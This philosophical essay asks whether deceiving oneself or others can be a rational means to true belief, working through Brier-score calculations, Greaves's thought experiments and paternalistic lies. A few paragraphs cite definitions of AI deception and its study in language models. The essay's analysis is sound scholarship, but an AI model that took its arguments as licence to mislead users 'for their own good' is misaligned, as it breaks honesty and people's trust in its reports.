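# Whether deception can be instrumentally rational for an agent that aims at true belief

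## The question and the terms it needs

Psychologists who study conformity, people's tendency to go along with a group, often hide the purpose of an experiment from its volunteers. In *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018) told 22 women at King's College London that the study concerned "motor preparation on perception", meaning whether preparing to type or speak an answer changes how a person sees a colour. Its real purpose was to measure how far a volunteer's answers would move towards those of other people. Each volunteer sat in a group of four and gave the shade of a grey square as a number, always answering last. The other three members worked for the experimenters and deliberately gave wrong numbers on some trials. The researchers explained the deception afterwards and found that only one volunteer had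 detected it.

The researchers wanted to learn something true, and part of their method was to give the volunteers a false belief. Had they announced the real topic, the volunteers could have guarded against the behaviour under study. More generally, can an agent that aims at true belief have good reason to deceive? The answer may depend on whether the agent wants true beliefs for itself, for a listener or for a whole community, and on whether it also wants money, status or safety. The question here is whether deception can serve the agent's aims, which is separate from whether it is morally acceptable.

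### Lying, misleading and deceiving

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. Some philosophers reject the last condition. Without it, a lie is any statement the speaker believes to be false, whether or not it deceives anyone.

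A person can lie without deceiving anyone about the facts. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The prisoner has lied, because he believes this is false, but the comrade happens to be there, so the guards are not deceived about where the man is. It is also possible to deceive without lying. John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has been sick for the past two weeks. Her answer is true, but she had a date with Valentino the night before. Philosophers call a misleading but truthful statement of this kind a palter.

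To mislead someone is to cause them to have a false or less accurate belief, on purpose or by accident. Deception is narrower because it excludes accidents, though philosophers disagree about which condition excludes them. On the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Many would also count keeping someone in a false belief that they would otherwise have lost.

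Vladimir Krstić, in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, objects that animals and plants deceive without intending anything. A low-ranking male Kitui monkey will sometimes give the leopard alarm when a strange male tries to join the group. The others flee up the trees, and the newcomer fails to get in. The standard analysis of deception in nature treats the call as a signal and counts it as deceptive because it misleads the others and systematically benefits the caller, and this benefit explains why the behaviour persists. A monkey that mistakes a bush for a leopard and gives the same call has merely made an error. Theorists of signalling still dispute the exact formula. Krstić's own functional account requires only that the behaviour mislead and that misleading be its function. The deceiver need not benefit, so the account can include deceiving people for their own good.

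Definitions that don't require intention also suit machines, since they leave open whether a machine intends anything. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) applies the term to AI behaviour that induces false beliefs and leads to outcomes in line with the system's objectives. A working definition can allow for either intention or benefit: deception is causing or sustaining a false or less accurate belief in someone, where the deceiver intends this or where it happens because it benefits the deceiver.

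Some definitions of deception would settle the question by stipulation. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports that Park and colleagues count an AI system as deceptive when it systematically leads people to believe falsehoods for the sake of "an outcome other than the truth". Under that definition, nobody could deceive for the sake of truth, and the volunteers in London were not deceived if the researchers wanted only truth. The definition may work well for classifying risks, but it is not evidence that false beliefs cannot be a means to true ones.

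### Credence, accuracy and the Brier score

Belief comes in degrees, called credences, which run from 0 (certainty that a proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A credence is more accurate the closer it is to 1 if the proposition is true, or to 0 if it is false.

The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared differences between each credence and the truth value, which is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. *Accuracy and Calibration*, an essay from the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, traces the score to the assessment of weather forecasts. If a forecaster has credence 0.8 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.3 that it will be windy, and the day turns out wet and still, her score is (1 − 0.8)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. Credences of 1 in rain and 0 in wind would have scored 0, and the reverse would have scored 2. Lower scores are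 better, although some works, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), put a minus sign in front so that higher is better.

The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that whatever credence a person has, she expects it to be more accurate than any alternative. Let her credence be *p*, and let *x* be any credence she might consider instead. The score she expects *x* to earn is

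*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*x* − *p*)².

The first term on the right does not depend on *x*, and the second is zero only when *x* equals *p*. Someone with credence 0.7 therefore expects a penalty of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and a larger one, 0.30, from reporting certainty. But if the penalty were the distance from the truth, without squaring, she would expect 0.42 from reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 from reporting certainty, so she would do better to exaggerate.

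A forecaster who wants a good Brier score thus has a reason to report what she thinks. Let *p* be a speaker's credence and *x* her listener's. The same formula implies that the speaker expects the listener to become more accurate whenever he moves closer to her view, however he gets there, so it does not give a general argument for candour.

Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, uses the idea to redefine lying so that a liar must expect her listener, if he trusts her, to end up less accurate about what she asserts. A footnote considers a speaker who has credence 0.6 in a proposition and a listener who has 0.9. She knows that his evidence will not let him fall much below 0.6, so she tells him the proposition is false to bring his credence down. If he lands on 0.6, the Brier score she expects for him improves from 0.33 to 0.24. Krauss is willing to say that this is not a lie. On the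 simpler usage it is a lie, provided that 0.6 is enough for belief, but it does not deceive the listener about the proposition itself, though it leaves him wrong about her opinion of it.

Deception in the service of truth always makes someone less accurate about one thing so that the same person or another becomes more accurate, either about something else or at a later time.

### Goals and means

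The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines an agent as instrumentally rational to the extent that it adopts suitable means to its ends. In decision theory, this means choosing the action with the highest expected utility. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence that the outcome will follow. An outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent values it.

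The credences are the agent's own, and they may be wrong. Someone who wants a gin and tonic and pours petrol from a bottle she believes contains gin has chosen coherently. Likewise, a deceiver who is mistaken about the facts can still be instrumentally rational. The agent's other options also matter. Flying to Alaska is a sure way to reach a job there, but a bad one if the fare exceeds the pay and a merchant ship offers free passage. Similarly, deception has to be better than saying nothing and better than every honest route to the same truth.

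None of this specifies what an agent should value. For belief, one answer is veritism, which Sylvan's *Veritism Unswamped* defines as the view that true belief is the sole fundamental epistemic good. Where belief comes in degrees, the good is accuracy. Pritchard's *In defense of veritism* notes that epistemologists once took the view for granted and now contest it. Littlejohn's *The Right in the Good* holds that the fundamental good is knowledge, and denies that accuracy is a good one should simply promote. This difference matters here because a true belief that rests on someone's lie may well fall short of knowledge. Veritism is the assumption most favourable to deception, since it attaches no value to how a true belief came about.

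A veritist can use the negative of the Brier score as a utility. In an example with invented figures, a researcher like those in London starts with credence 0.5 that people will conform on a certain task. If she announces her topic and learns nothing from the session, her expected score stays at 0.25. If she uses a cover story, she expects to end up 90 per cent sure of an answer that will be right nine times in ten, so her expected score is 0.09. Even if there is a one in five chance that the volunteers see through the story and she learns nothing, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.122, so deceiving them is still the better means. This calculation includes only her own accuracy. If the volunteers' accuracy matters to her too, she must also count their false belief about the study against the cover story, for as long as they hold it. An honest method with an expected score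 of 0.10 would be better than the cover story even if only her own accuracy mattered.

### Four cases

The cases differ in who comes to believe something false and in whose accuracy the deceiver wants to improve.

| Case | Who acquires the false belief | Whose accuracy is the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Self | The agent | The agent's own |
| Listener | A listener | That listener's |
| Source | Someone with something to reveal | The deceiver's own |
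| Community | Some members of a group | The group's as a whole |

An agent might also deceive itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* retells an example from the philosopher Richard Fumerton, in which a person with no evidence that God exists believes it anyway to improve the chance of a grant from a religious funder, and the grant would lead to many true beliefs. Under the traditional definition of deception, a self-deceiver must intentionally cause itself to believe what it already thinks is false, which Krstić considers apparently impossible. A functional definition does not require that intention.

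A deceiver may aim at true belief in the listener. Pruss (2025), in *Epistemically paternalistic lies*, describes two students of the same religion. Alice asks Bob to pray for her exam, and she gets 91 per cent. She is more confident in their religion than he is, so she tells him she got 94, to raise his confidence a little. The mark matters to Bob only as evidence about the religion, which is very important to him, and he has no plausible way of finding out the real mark. Alice thinks a trivial error about her mark will make his belief about the religion more accurate. Philosophers call this epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with what people learn or hear, without their consent, to make their beliefs more accurate. The listener can also be a whole public. Lepoutre (2025), in *Educational Falsehoods*, argues that in non-ideal circumstances falsehoods can be indispensable for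 educating people about urgent scientific matters.

The London experiment is a case of deceiving a source. An interrogator who misleads a suspect to learn what happened also deceives a source.

The community case depends on a difference between what is best for each inquirer and what is best for all of them. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, whose work the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, modelled this by giving each research programme a chance of success that depends on how many people join it. Suppose that an eleventh researcher would raise one programme's chance from 0.60 to 0.61, while a third researcher would raise a rival's from 0.10 to 0.20. A newcomer who wants to be on the winning team joins the first, but the community gains more if she joins the second. A false report that overstated the rival's chances might lead her to join it. Kitcher's own argument doesn't need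 false reports, because he suggested that ambitions such as fame could spread researchers out. Later models by Kevin Zollman and others found that a community can sometimes do better with less than full communication. Whether lying could have the same benefit is a further question.

Some agents have practical goals rather than the goal of true belief. A swindler who invents a dead uncle and a fortune, for example, wants the transfer fee and doesn't care whether anyone ends up better informed. He still has reason to keep his own beliefs accurate, because accurate beliefs help people get what they want, but other people's accuracy matters to him only when it benefits him. Most real agents have both kinds of goal. A scientist may want both the truth and a promotion, and a lie that looks like a sacrifice for truth may be motivated more by the desire for promotion.

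### Useful, believable, permissible

Whether deception serves a goal is a separate question from whether the resulting belief is epistemically rational, that is, reasonable for the believer to hold. Epistemic consequentialism, the view that beliefs or epistemic practices are right in so far as they promote epistemic goods such as accuracy, threatens to merge the two questions, and the grant case is a standard objection to it. The belief in God may lead to many true beliefs, but it still looks unjustified because the person has no evidence for it. Some consequentialists reply by limiting which consequences count, while others accept that the belief is justified and try to explain away the oddness of that verdict. Bob's position is nearly the reverse, since his increased confidence may be a perfectly reasonable response to the falsehood Alice told him.

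Whether a deception is morally permissible is also a separate question from whether it is instrumentally rational. Pruss calls Alice's lie "clearly morally wrong" and concludes that maximising epistemic utility is not all that governs communication, but the lie would still, as she sees it, work. Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, observes that a person ought not to take wicked means, even to an end she has. Research rules also separate permission from what a deception would achieve. Under the American regulations that William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception* sets out, however much the researchers stand to learn, a study that deceives its participants can qualify for exemption only if they agree beforehand to be unaware of or misled about its purpose.

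Arguments and thought experiments can show that deceiving for the sake of truth is coherent, and which assumptions about value it needs. Models can show when it would be worthwhile, given what the parties know about each other, but only under the conditions the modeller builds in. Experiments can show what people and machines do, but a false statement that misleads a listener does not by itself show that the speaker made it because they expected it to mislead. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* stresses this gap for language models.

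## Thought experiments: accepting one false belief to gain many true ones

When someone deceives herself for the sake of truth, the same person suffers the harm and receives the benefit. Hilary Greaves published several cases of this kind in 2013 to test epistemic decision theory, which judges credences by how well they serve the goal of accuracy. *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (Konek and Levinstein 2017) sets out the hardest of them, which Greaves called Imps. Emily is walking through a garden and can plainly see a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse. They can read her mind, and each will come out to play with chance 1 − *x*/2, where *x* is her credence that there is a child in front of her.

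Emily has to settle on eleven credences, one that there is a child in front of her and ten about whether each child in the summerhouse will come out. Suppose she believes what she sees and sets *x*, her credence in the child in front of her, to 1. Each of the others then has an even chance of coming out, so the best she can do is a credence of 0.5 for each. Each of these ten credences will be off by 0.5 whether or not the child comes out, so her Brier score will be 10 × 0.5² = 2.5. Now suppose she can make herself certain that there is no child in front of her. All ten others will then come out, and she can be certain of that too. She scores 0 on those ten and 1 on the child she denies, for a total of 1. Lower scores are better, so the false belief makes her credences more accurate overall.

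The number of children decides the matter. With *n* children in the summerhouse, and the best available credences about them, Emily's expected score is

(1 − *x*)² + *n*(*x*/2)(1 − *x*/2) = 1 + (*n*/4 − 1) *x*(2 − *x*).

The first term on the left is her error about the child in view, and the second is her remaining uncertainty about the others. On the right, *x*(2 − *x*) rises from 0 to 1 as *x* does. With three other children or fewer, she does best to be certain that the visible child is there. With four, every credence scores 1. With five or more, she does best to be certain that the child is not there, and a credence of 0.5 gets her less than half of the benefit. With ten, for example, it scores 2.125, much closer to the 2.5 she gets with a credence of 1 than to the 1 she gets with a credence of 0.

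### Cheaper bribes

Emily's penalty is a full point because she denies something she can see. Andow (2023), in *Epistemic deontology, epistemic trade-offs, and Kant’s formula of humanity*, describes a bribe with a smaller penalty, based on a case by Elstein and Jenkins. Adriana has no reason to believe or disbelieve some proposition. A powerful Truth Fairy credibly promises that if she believes it, the fairy will arrange for her to have a great many true beliefs and very few false ones. The fairy promises nothing about the proposition itself. If Adriana moves from a credence of 0.5 to certainty, her expected penalty on that proposition rises by a quarter of a point, from 0.25 to 0.5, though her belief may turn out to be true.

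In the grant case, which needs no magic, a scientist must believe in God to win research money. Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, credits the case to Roderick Firth and takes his version from Richard Fumerton. Berker's scientist is an atheist who has thought long and hard about the question, so believing in God would mean believing what the scientist now takes to be false. The Brier score can measure the expected loss of accuracy. For someone with credence *p*, moving to *x* adds (*x* − *p*)² to the expected penalty. If the scientist has a credence of 0.05 that God exists and the funders require 0.95, the move adds 0.81. If the research would settle twenty questions on which the scientist would otherwise remain at 0.5, it reduces the penalty by 20 × 0.25 = 5.

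These figures are invented, but the imbalance comes from the measure itself. The agent can lose at most one point on any single proposition, while the reward can cover any number of propositions. An agent who cares much more about God than about chemistry could give the question about God more weight, and the reward would then have to be larger. Berker points out that counting only important truths does not remove the problem, since important truths can also conflict.

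### When pretending would do

Each of these stories includes a detail that prevents the agent from taking the easier route of pretending. Berker's scientist is "such a bad liar" that only real belief will convince the review board. *Tradeoffs, Self-Promotion, and Epistemic Teleology*, a defence of epistemic consequentialism, retells the case with a chemist called Carrie. She is a terrible liar, and her funders are very good at detecting faked faith. In another of Greaves's cases, Promotion, Alice has an insecure boss who prefers unconfident staff. If her credence that she will be promoted is *x*, her chance of promotion is 1 − *x*. She is "useless at play-acting", so she cannot seem unconfident without being so.

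Without that clause Alice's problem disappears. In Greaves's version, her expected score is (1 − *x*)³ + *x*³, which is lowest at *x* = 0.5, where it is 0.25. If she could act as though she had no hope of promotion, her boss would be certain to promote her, so she could be certain of the promotion and score 0. She would also get the job, instead of having only an even chance of it. The boss would be left with a false belief about her confidence. Deceiving the boss therefore serves both her accuracy and her career better than any change she can make to her own beliefs.

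The scientist's choice depends on how good a liar the scientist is. With the figures above, sincere conversion gains 5 − 0.81 = 4.19 points, assuming that it succeeds. A lie doesn't reduce the scientist's accuracy, but it may fail. If the board believes the lie nine times in ten, lying gains 4.5 points on average and is better than conversion. If the board believes it eight times in ten, lying gains 4 points and conversion is better. The scientist loses more from a failed lie when the grant is larger. If the research were worth 50 points, the lie would have to succeed more than 98 per cent of the time to beat conversion. This calculation counts only the scientist's accuracy and leaves out the harm of giving the board a false belief.

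In some of the most familiar examples of useful self-deception, deceiving someone else would also be useful, but the agent is stipulated to be unable to do it. Carrie also lacks the honest option of getting funding elsewhere, because no other group is interested in funding her.

Pretending to hold a belief does not help when its effect depends on actually holding it. In Greaves's case Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence, *x*, that he will succeed. His expected inaccuracy score is *x*(1 − *x*), which is zero when *x* is 0 or 1. Accuracy alone therefore gives him no reason to prefer certainty that he will land safely to certainty that he will fall, but his wish to stay alive does. Strictly, becoming certain of success would not be self-deception, because the belief would come true.

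A milder version of the same effect leads to a real conflict. *Tradeoffs, Self-Promotion, and Epistemic Teleology* describes Jane, who has a disease that is almost always fatal and is more likely to recover if she sincerely believes she will. Suppose the belief raises her chance from 2 to 10 per cent. An accurate pessimist would expect a score of about 0.02 on the question of her recovery. If Jane is certain she will recover, she can expect 0.9. On that question alone, accuracy counts heavily against the belief, but a person who wants to live has an excellent reason to acquire it.

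### Evidential and causal verdicts

The usual way of calculating an expected score assumes that the facts do not depend on which credence the agent adopts. Konek and Levinstein use an ordinary decision to show what goes wrong when that kind of assumption fails. Someone who treats it as already settled whether she will eat well or go hungry tonight will always leave the oven off, because that saves gas either way. Decision theorists have repaired this in two ways: evidential decision theory weights each outcome by how likely it is given that the agent performs the act, while causal decision theory weights it by how likely the act would make it.

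Greaves's case Embezzlement separates the two. Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague has embezzled money. The colleague predicts Charlie's beliefs very reliably, and has had a chance to scramble some files. The more strongly he predicted that Charlie would think him guilty, the more likely he was to scramble them. If he did, a coin toss decided whether each statement in them was replaced by its negation. Charlie has now read the files. If she believes he is guilty, her belief is evidence that he scrambled them, and she should have a credence of 0.5 in each statement. If she were certain he was innocent, that would be evidence that he left the files alone, and she could trust every statement.

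On the evidential theory the arithmetic is the same as in Imps, so with more than four statements Charlie should deny her colleague's guilt. On the causal theory she should not, because the files are already fixed and denying his guilt would lose her a point without improving any of the statements. Most people would agree with the causal theory here. But in Imps Emily's credence affects what the children do, so on both theories she should deny that the child is there. Greaves tried other variants and found none that matched the intuition that Emily should believe her eyes. She concluded that the ordinary idea of epistemic rationality does not fit any theory on which the rationality of a credence depends on its results.

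Konek and Levinstein think a consequentialist can avoid this conclusion by separating a state of belief from the act of getting into it. They borrow Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, he has made a mistake, but if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the notes. Actions, like the man's purchases, are good so far as they make the world match what someone wants. Beliefs are like the notes, and are good so far as they match the world, whatever they cause.

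Emily's judgement of the belief state then differs from her judgement of the act of adopting it. Whatever credence she adopts, she has conclusive evidence that a child is in front of her, so she should regard a state that includes certainty about the child as more accurate than one that denies it. This holds even after she has taken the bribe, when her own credence is 0. Yet adopting credence 0 still produces more accuracy than any alternative. Konek and Levinstein accept both results. They hold that if accuracy is all she wants, taking the bribe "does the best job of getting Emily what she wants", and that it leaves her epistemically irrational. James Joyce, a founder of the accuracy-based approach, also denies that measuring beliefs by accuracy commits anyone to endorsing such trades.

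This may well be the right account of epistemic rationality, but Konek and Levinstein concede the main point about instrumental rationality. Choosing a means to an end is choosing an act, and they agree that the act of self-deception is Emily's best means.

### Berker's objection

Berker doubts that any form of epistemic consequentialism can be right about belief. Critics of utilitarianism complain that it ignores the separateness of persons, because it allows a surgeon to kill one patient for organs that would save five. Berker thinks epistemic consequentialism ignores the separateness of propositions in the same way. He notes that nearly everyone accepts some trade-offs between people in ethics, but he accepts none between propositions. On his view, whether the scientist is justified in believing in God does not depend on how much chemistry research the belief would make possible.

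A consequentialist could reply that later effects do not count, or that the goal is only to have true beliefs now. Berker finds both restrictions arbitrary, and adds that the second fits badly with deliberation, which takes time and aims at a belief the thinker does not yet have. He also describes a case in which the gain is immediate. A person knows that exactly one of three plausible propositions is false, cannot work out which, gives up and goes on believing all three. The person then holds two true beliefs and one false one, which looks like a net gain.

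That case works against a theory that only counts true and false beliefs, but not against the Brier score. Certainty in all three propositions gets a penalty of 1, whereas a credence of two-thirds in each gets 2 × (1/3)² + (2/3)² ≈ 0.67. Someone who wants accuracy would therefore already have a reason not to be certain of all three, and wouldn't need a separate rule against trading accuracy about one proposition for accuracy about another.

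Many defenders of consequentialism reply that it should judge methods of forming beliefs, and judge single beliefs only by the methods that produced them. Reliabilism takes this approach, counting a belief as justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Berker's counterexample is a person who believes, of every number they consider, that it is not prime. This person is wrong about 168 of the numbers below a thousand, and the error rate keeps falling as the numbers grow. The method is very reliable, but the belief that 7 is not prime still looks unjustified.

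*Tradeoffs, Self-Promotion, and Epistemic Teleology* sketches a version of reliabilism that can handle this. A process counts as reliable on a question only if it is right more often than not and no other available process would do better on that question. Trying to divide 7 by smaller numbers is a better way to find out whether it is prime, and Carrie has better ways to find out whether God exists than asking what her funders want. Berker anticipates this kind of reply and answers that one can stipulate that a person has no better method available. But it is less obvious that such a person has done anything wrong. Ahlstrom-Vij and Dunn, in *A Defence of Epistemic Consequentialism*, argue more generally that his objections do not undermine reliabilism.

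*The Truth Fairy and the Indirect Epistemic Consequentialist* (2020) accepts that the fairy's offer defeats the direct view, on which one should believe whatever has the best expected epistemic results, and finds an indirect version more promising. But Andow (2017), in *Epistemic Consequentialism, Truth Fairies and Worse Fairies*, had already introduced a Worse Fairy, who rewards people for adopting a method. If the right method is the one with the best overall results, her offer is as much a problem for the indirect view as the first fairy's is for the direct view.

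Judging a method only by the beliefs it produces rules out accepting one false belief to gain many true ones, so in his later paper Andow adds a case in which using a bad method makes it accurate. Fairies come into existence in the homes of children who attribute every sparkle and tinkle to fairies, and soon fairies really do cause most of the sparkles there. A child who adopts the method on a whim, against all the evidence, ends up mostly right but still seems irrational. Andow models his alternative on Kant's principle that one must always treat humanity as an end and never merely as a means. On a view like this, some beliefs are forbidden even if holding them would lead to many true ones.

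None of this shows that the scientist chose a bad means. Berker himself says that believing in God would greatly further the goals that veritism sets for the scientist. He objects that the belief would still be unjustified, and both sides of the later debate mostly argue about that. Replacing truth with knowledge as the thing to be promoted doesn't help much either, because the scientist would gain a great deal of knowledge in the laboratory by holding one belief that isn't knowledge. Only an agent who doesn't treat truth or knowledge as something to maximise has a reason in principle to turn the money down.

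### Carrying out the plan

The practical difficulties are more serious. Most people cannot believe something just because they would be paid to. Konek and Levinstein acknowledge in a note that we cannot directly control which credences we adopt, but they evaluate the act of adopting them anyway. Gao, in *Self-deception and pragmatic encroachment*, reports a similar point from the philosopher Mark Schroeder, that a reward for believing something does not produce the belief directly, so the person needs an indirect strategy. Pascal advised would-be believers to take holy water and attend masses until faith came. A chemist could try this before the grant deadline, but it takes time, may fail, and may change other beliefs too.

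Philosophers also disagree about whether people deceive themselves deliberately. Gao contrasts the view that they do with the view that a desire or emotion biases how they treat the evidence, without any plan. Gao's example is Marco, who still believes that his son is friendly despite several reports from a teacher and incidents he has seen himself. He badly wants it to be true and would be ashamed if it were not. If most self-deception is like Marco's, it protects people from shame and anxiety rather than responding to the prospect of true beliefs elsewhere, and it improves accuracy only by luck.

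Practical stakes can still affect what a person believes. In another of Gao's cases, Allison has good evidence that her husband is having an affair, and is secretly having one herself. If she comes to believe he is, she will sue for divorce, which will start an investigation of them both. If she is wrong about him, she will lose half her property. She withholds belief. Gao argues that this can be rational for someone with limited capacities, though an ideally rational person would follow the evidence. Withholding belief is reasonable because of the money at risk, so the case doesn't support the idea that ignoring evidence makes her more accurate.

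Even if an agent can control her beliefs, she has to avoid undoing the plan. As long as Emily remembers seeing the child, she will regard her denial as a mistake, and an ordinary thinker would correct it. She would therefore have to forget what she saw but remember how the summerhouse children decide whether to come out. If she also forgets how they decide, she loses her reason for expecting them. Her credences about them will go back to 0.5 just as all ten appear, and her score will be 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, worse than if she had been honest from the start.

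The scientist is better placed because the grant pays for experiments, whose results will be just as informative even if the scientist forgets the reason for converting. The scientist could even stop believing in God once the money arrives, as long as the funders do not check again.

False beliefs also spread through inference. If Emily is certain that there is no child in front of her, she must also reject "there is a child in front of me and the first summerhouse child will come out", which is true. There are ten such combined propositions, one for each summerhouse child. She loses 10 points by denying them all, whereas an honest Emily would have a credence of 0.5 in each and lose 2.5. Counting the original eleven propositions as well, she loses 11 points if she deceives herself and 5 if she is honest, so self-deception no longer improves her overall accuracy.

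Joyce and Brian Weatherson have made this reply to Greaves, and it becomes stronger as more propositions are counted. Konek and Levinstein's general definition of the Brier score averages over every proposition that can be built from the basic ones, although they score only the original eleven when they work through Imps. The self-deceived Emily is certain of a world that differs from the real one, so she gets exactly half of all these propositions wrong. If the average weights them all equally, her penalty is 0.5, while an honest Emily's is just under 0.25, however many children are in the summerhouse.

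The reply does not rule out every bribe. Suppose the children asked Emily only to lower her credence in the visible child to 0.9, and in return all ten were certain to come out. Her average penalty over all propositions would be 0.005, far below the penalty for staying honest. It also matters which truths she cares about. Hardly anyone wants an accurate opinion on every combination of facts, and a chemist may not care whether God exists *and* a certain compound dissolves in water. But the reply does show that the harm a false belief does to accuracy is easy to underestimate. One false belief brings others with it, and they do more damage the more often the agent reasons from it. Self-deception is safest when the distortion is small and the subject is isolated, but agents may not be offered rewards for that kind.

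### Epistemic innocence

Outside thought experiments, the nearest thing to a useful false belief comes from research on delusion, memory and bias. Lisa Bortolotti, Ema Sullivan-Bissett and others call a faulty belief or memory epistemically innocent if it brings a significant epistemic benefit, such as helping the person gain or keep true beliefs, and if the person has no available alternative that is less faulty and would bring the same benefit. They have applied the idea to excessive optimism, some delusions, and the explanations people invent for their own choices without knowing the real causes.

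Distorted memories in dementia are perhaps the clearest example of a false belief that helps preserve true ones. A person may tell a partly false story about her past that helps her hold on to true beliefs about who she is and what she has done. The distortion would not be excusable if she could still remember the events accurately. An accurate account may be unavailable because the memory or evidence is gone, because the person cannot bear to accept it, or because it would not seem to her to explain anything.

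The second condition resembles the requirement that deception be better than any honest route to the same truth. But innocence is a weaker verdict than instrumental rationality, because a delusion can meet both conditions while doing far more harm than good to a person's beliefs. Nobody has added up what the people in these cases get right and wrong with the false belief and without it, as one can in Imps. These people also do not adopt their beliefs as a means to anything. A clinician may have grounds for not rushing to correct a memory that still supports true beliefs, but these cases do not show that a person with better options would gain by acquiring one like it.

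## Accuracy calculations: misleading a listener for the listener's own good

A speaker can give a listener a false belief without forgetting the truth herself, whereas Emily could carry out her plan in the garden only by losing track of what she had seen. However, the speaker has only her own opinion to go on when she judges what would make the listener more accurate, and that opinion may be wrong.

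The earlier formula for an expected Brier score applies here too. If the speaker's credence in some proposition is *p* and the listener's is *b*, the penalty she expects for him is

(*b* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term, *p*(1 − *p*), is the penalty she expects for herself, and nothing she tells him will change it. She can reduce only the first term, the square of the distance between their credences.

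### Alice's extra marks

Pruss gives no credences for Alice and Bob, the students who share a religion, so the figures here are invented. Suppose Alice's credence in the religion is 0.9. If she tells Bob her real exam mark, 91 per cent, his credence will be 0.70, and if she tells him she got 94, it will be 0.75. She expects his penalty to be 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 if she is honest and 0.0225 + 0.09 = 0.1125 if she lies. She therefore expects the lie to improve his accuracy about the religion by 0.0175.

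But Bob also becomes certain that Alice got 94, which is false and lowers his accuracy score by a full point. Alice should therefore expect the lie to improve his overall accuracy only if the mark has less than 0.0175 (about one fifty-seventh) of the weight of the religious question. If his mistaken denial that she got 91 counts as a separate error, the loss doubles and the limit falls to 0.00875. In Pruss's example, Bob cares about the mark only as evidence, so the condition is easy to meet, but few real falsehoods are so isolated. In a more realistic case, Bob might also use the mark to decide whether to take the same course or ask Alice for help with it.

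A move from 0.70 to 0.75 is also a lot to expect from three marks. It raises Bob's odds from 7:3 to 3:1, so he would have to treat a 94 as noticeably better evidence of an answered prayer than a 91. If he moved only to 0.71, the gain would be 0.0039, and the mark would have to carry less than 1/250 of the weight. Alice could claim a perfect score to move him further, but he would be more likely to doubt it.

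### When the speaker is mistaken

Now suppose that Alice is overconfident and the evidence supports a credence of 0.6. The same lie then increases Bob's error relative to that credence from 0.1 to 0.15, which raises his expected penalty by 0.0225 − 0.01 = 0.0125. The lie helps only if the evidence supports a credence above 0.725, the midpoint between the credence Bob would otherwise have had and the one the lie gives him.

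Alice cannot check this against her own credence, because at 0.9 she will always conclude that the lie helps. If she came to think that 0.9 and 0.6 were equally likely to be the right credence, she should lower hers to 0.75, and the expected gain would shrink to 0.0025. Overconfidence makes deception look more useful than it is. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, warns that people who plan to interfere with others' beliefs have the same biases as the people they hope to correct, and tend to overrate their own rationality.

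Bullock (*Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*) describes an extreme case in which a speaker believes that a malevolent force reverses whatever she tells people. She says that smoking is harmless so that her listener will believe it is harmful. Like the person who pours petrol believing it is gin, she has chosen a sensible means given what she believes. Bullock denies that the interference is justified, because the speaker has no good reason to expect it to help.

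Bob can make the same calculation about Alice. He thinks she is too confident, and he would also expect to improve her accuracy by 0.0175 if he could lower her credence from 0.9 to 0.85 by inventing an unanswered prayer. If the evidence supports a credence between 0.725 and 0.875, both lies help. Outside that range, one of them does harm. If both lies succeed, the sum of Alice's and Bob's penalties on the religious question falls by 0.015 whether the religion is true or false, because their average credence stays the same while the distance between them halves. But they could get the same benefit by telling each other their credences and each moving partway toward the other's.

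The formula leaves out the condition that Alice must have some reason to think she is better placed to judge than Bob. If she considers him as well informed as she is, his lower credence is a reason for her to lower her own. When she does have a reason to trust her judgment over his, she can often just tell him what it is. Deception has an advantage over telling him only when she cannot share her reason or expects him to misjudge it.

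### The prospect of more evidence

Alice could also wait for Bob to see more evidence. In *Information Validates the Prior*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) prove a theorem about two people who start with different credences, know that they differ, and correctly update on evidence by Bayes' rule. Each should expect new evidence to bring the other, on average, closer to their own starting view without going past it, and more informative evidence to bring the other closer still. Here, one source of evidence is more informative than another if adding random noise to it could reproduce the other. The theorem puts some conditions on the starting opinions and the evidence, but they always hold when the only question is whether one proposition is true.

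Suppose that new evidence about the religion will be right eight times in ten. Favourable evidence will raise Bob's credence from 0.70 to 0.903, and unfavourable evidence will lower it to 0.368. He thinks the chance of favourable evidence is 0.62, so he expects his credence to stay at 0.70 on average, as anyone who updates correctly must expect of their own credence. Alice's credence is 0.9, so she thinks the chance of favourable evidence is 0.74 and expects Bob's credence to average 0.764. She would expect an average of 0.820 if the evidence were right nine times in ten, and 0.9 if it were conclusive. Bob expects the evidence that is right eight times in ten to lower Alice's credence from 0.9 to an average of 0.866.

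In this example, Alice expects honest evidence to lower Bob's penalty from 0.13 to 0.106, whereas the inflated mark would lower it only to 0.1125 and leave him with a false belief about the exam. Bob would also welcome the evidence, since he expects it to make him more accurate, while the lie would make him slightly less accurate by his own estimate.

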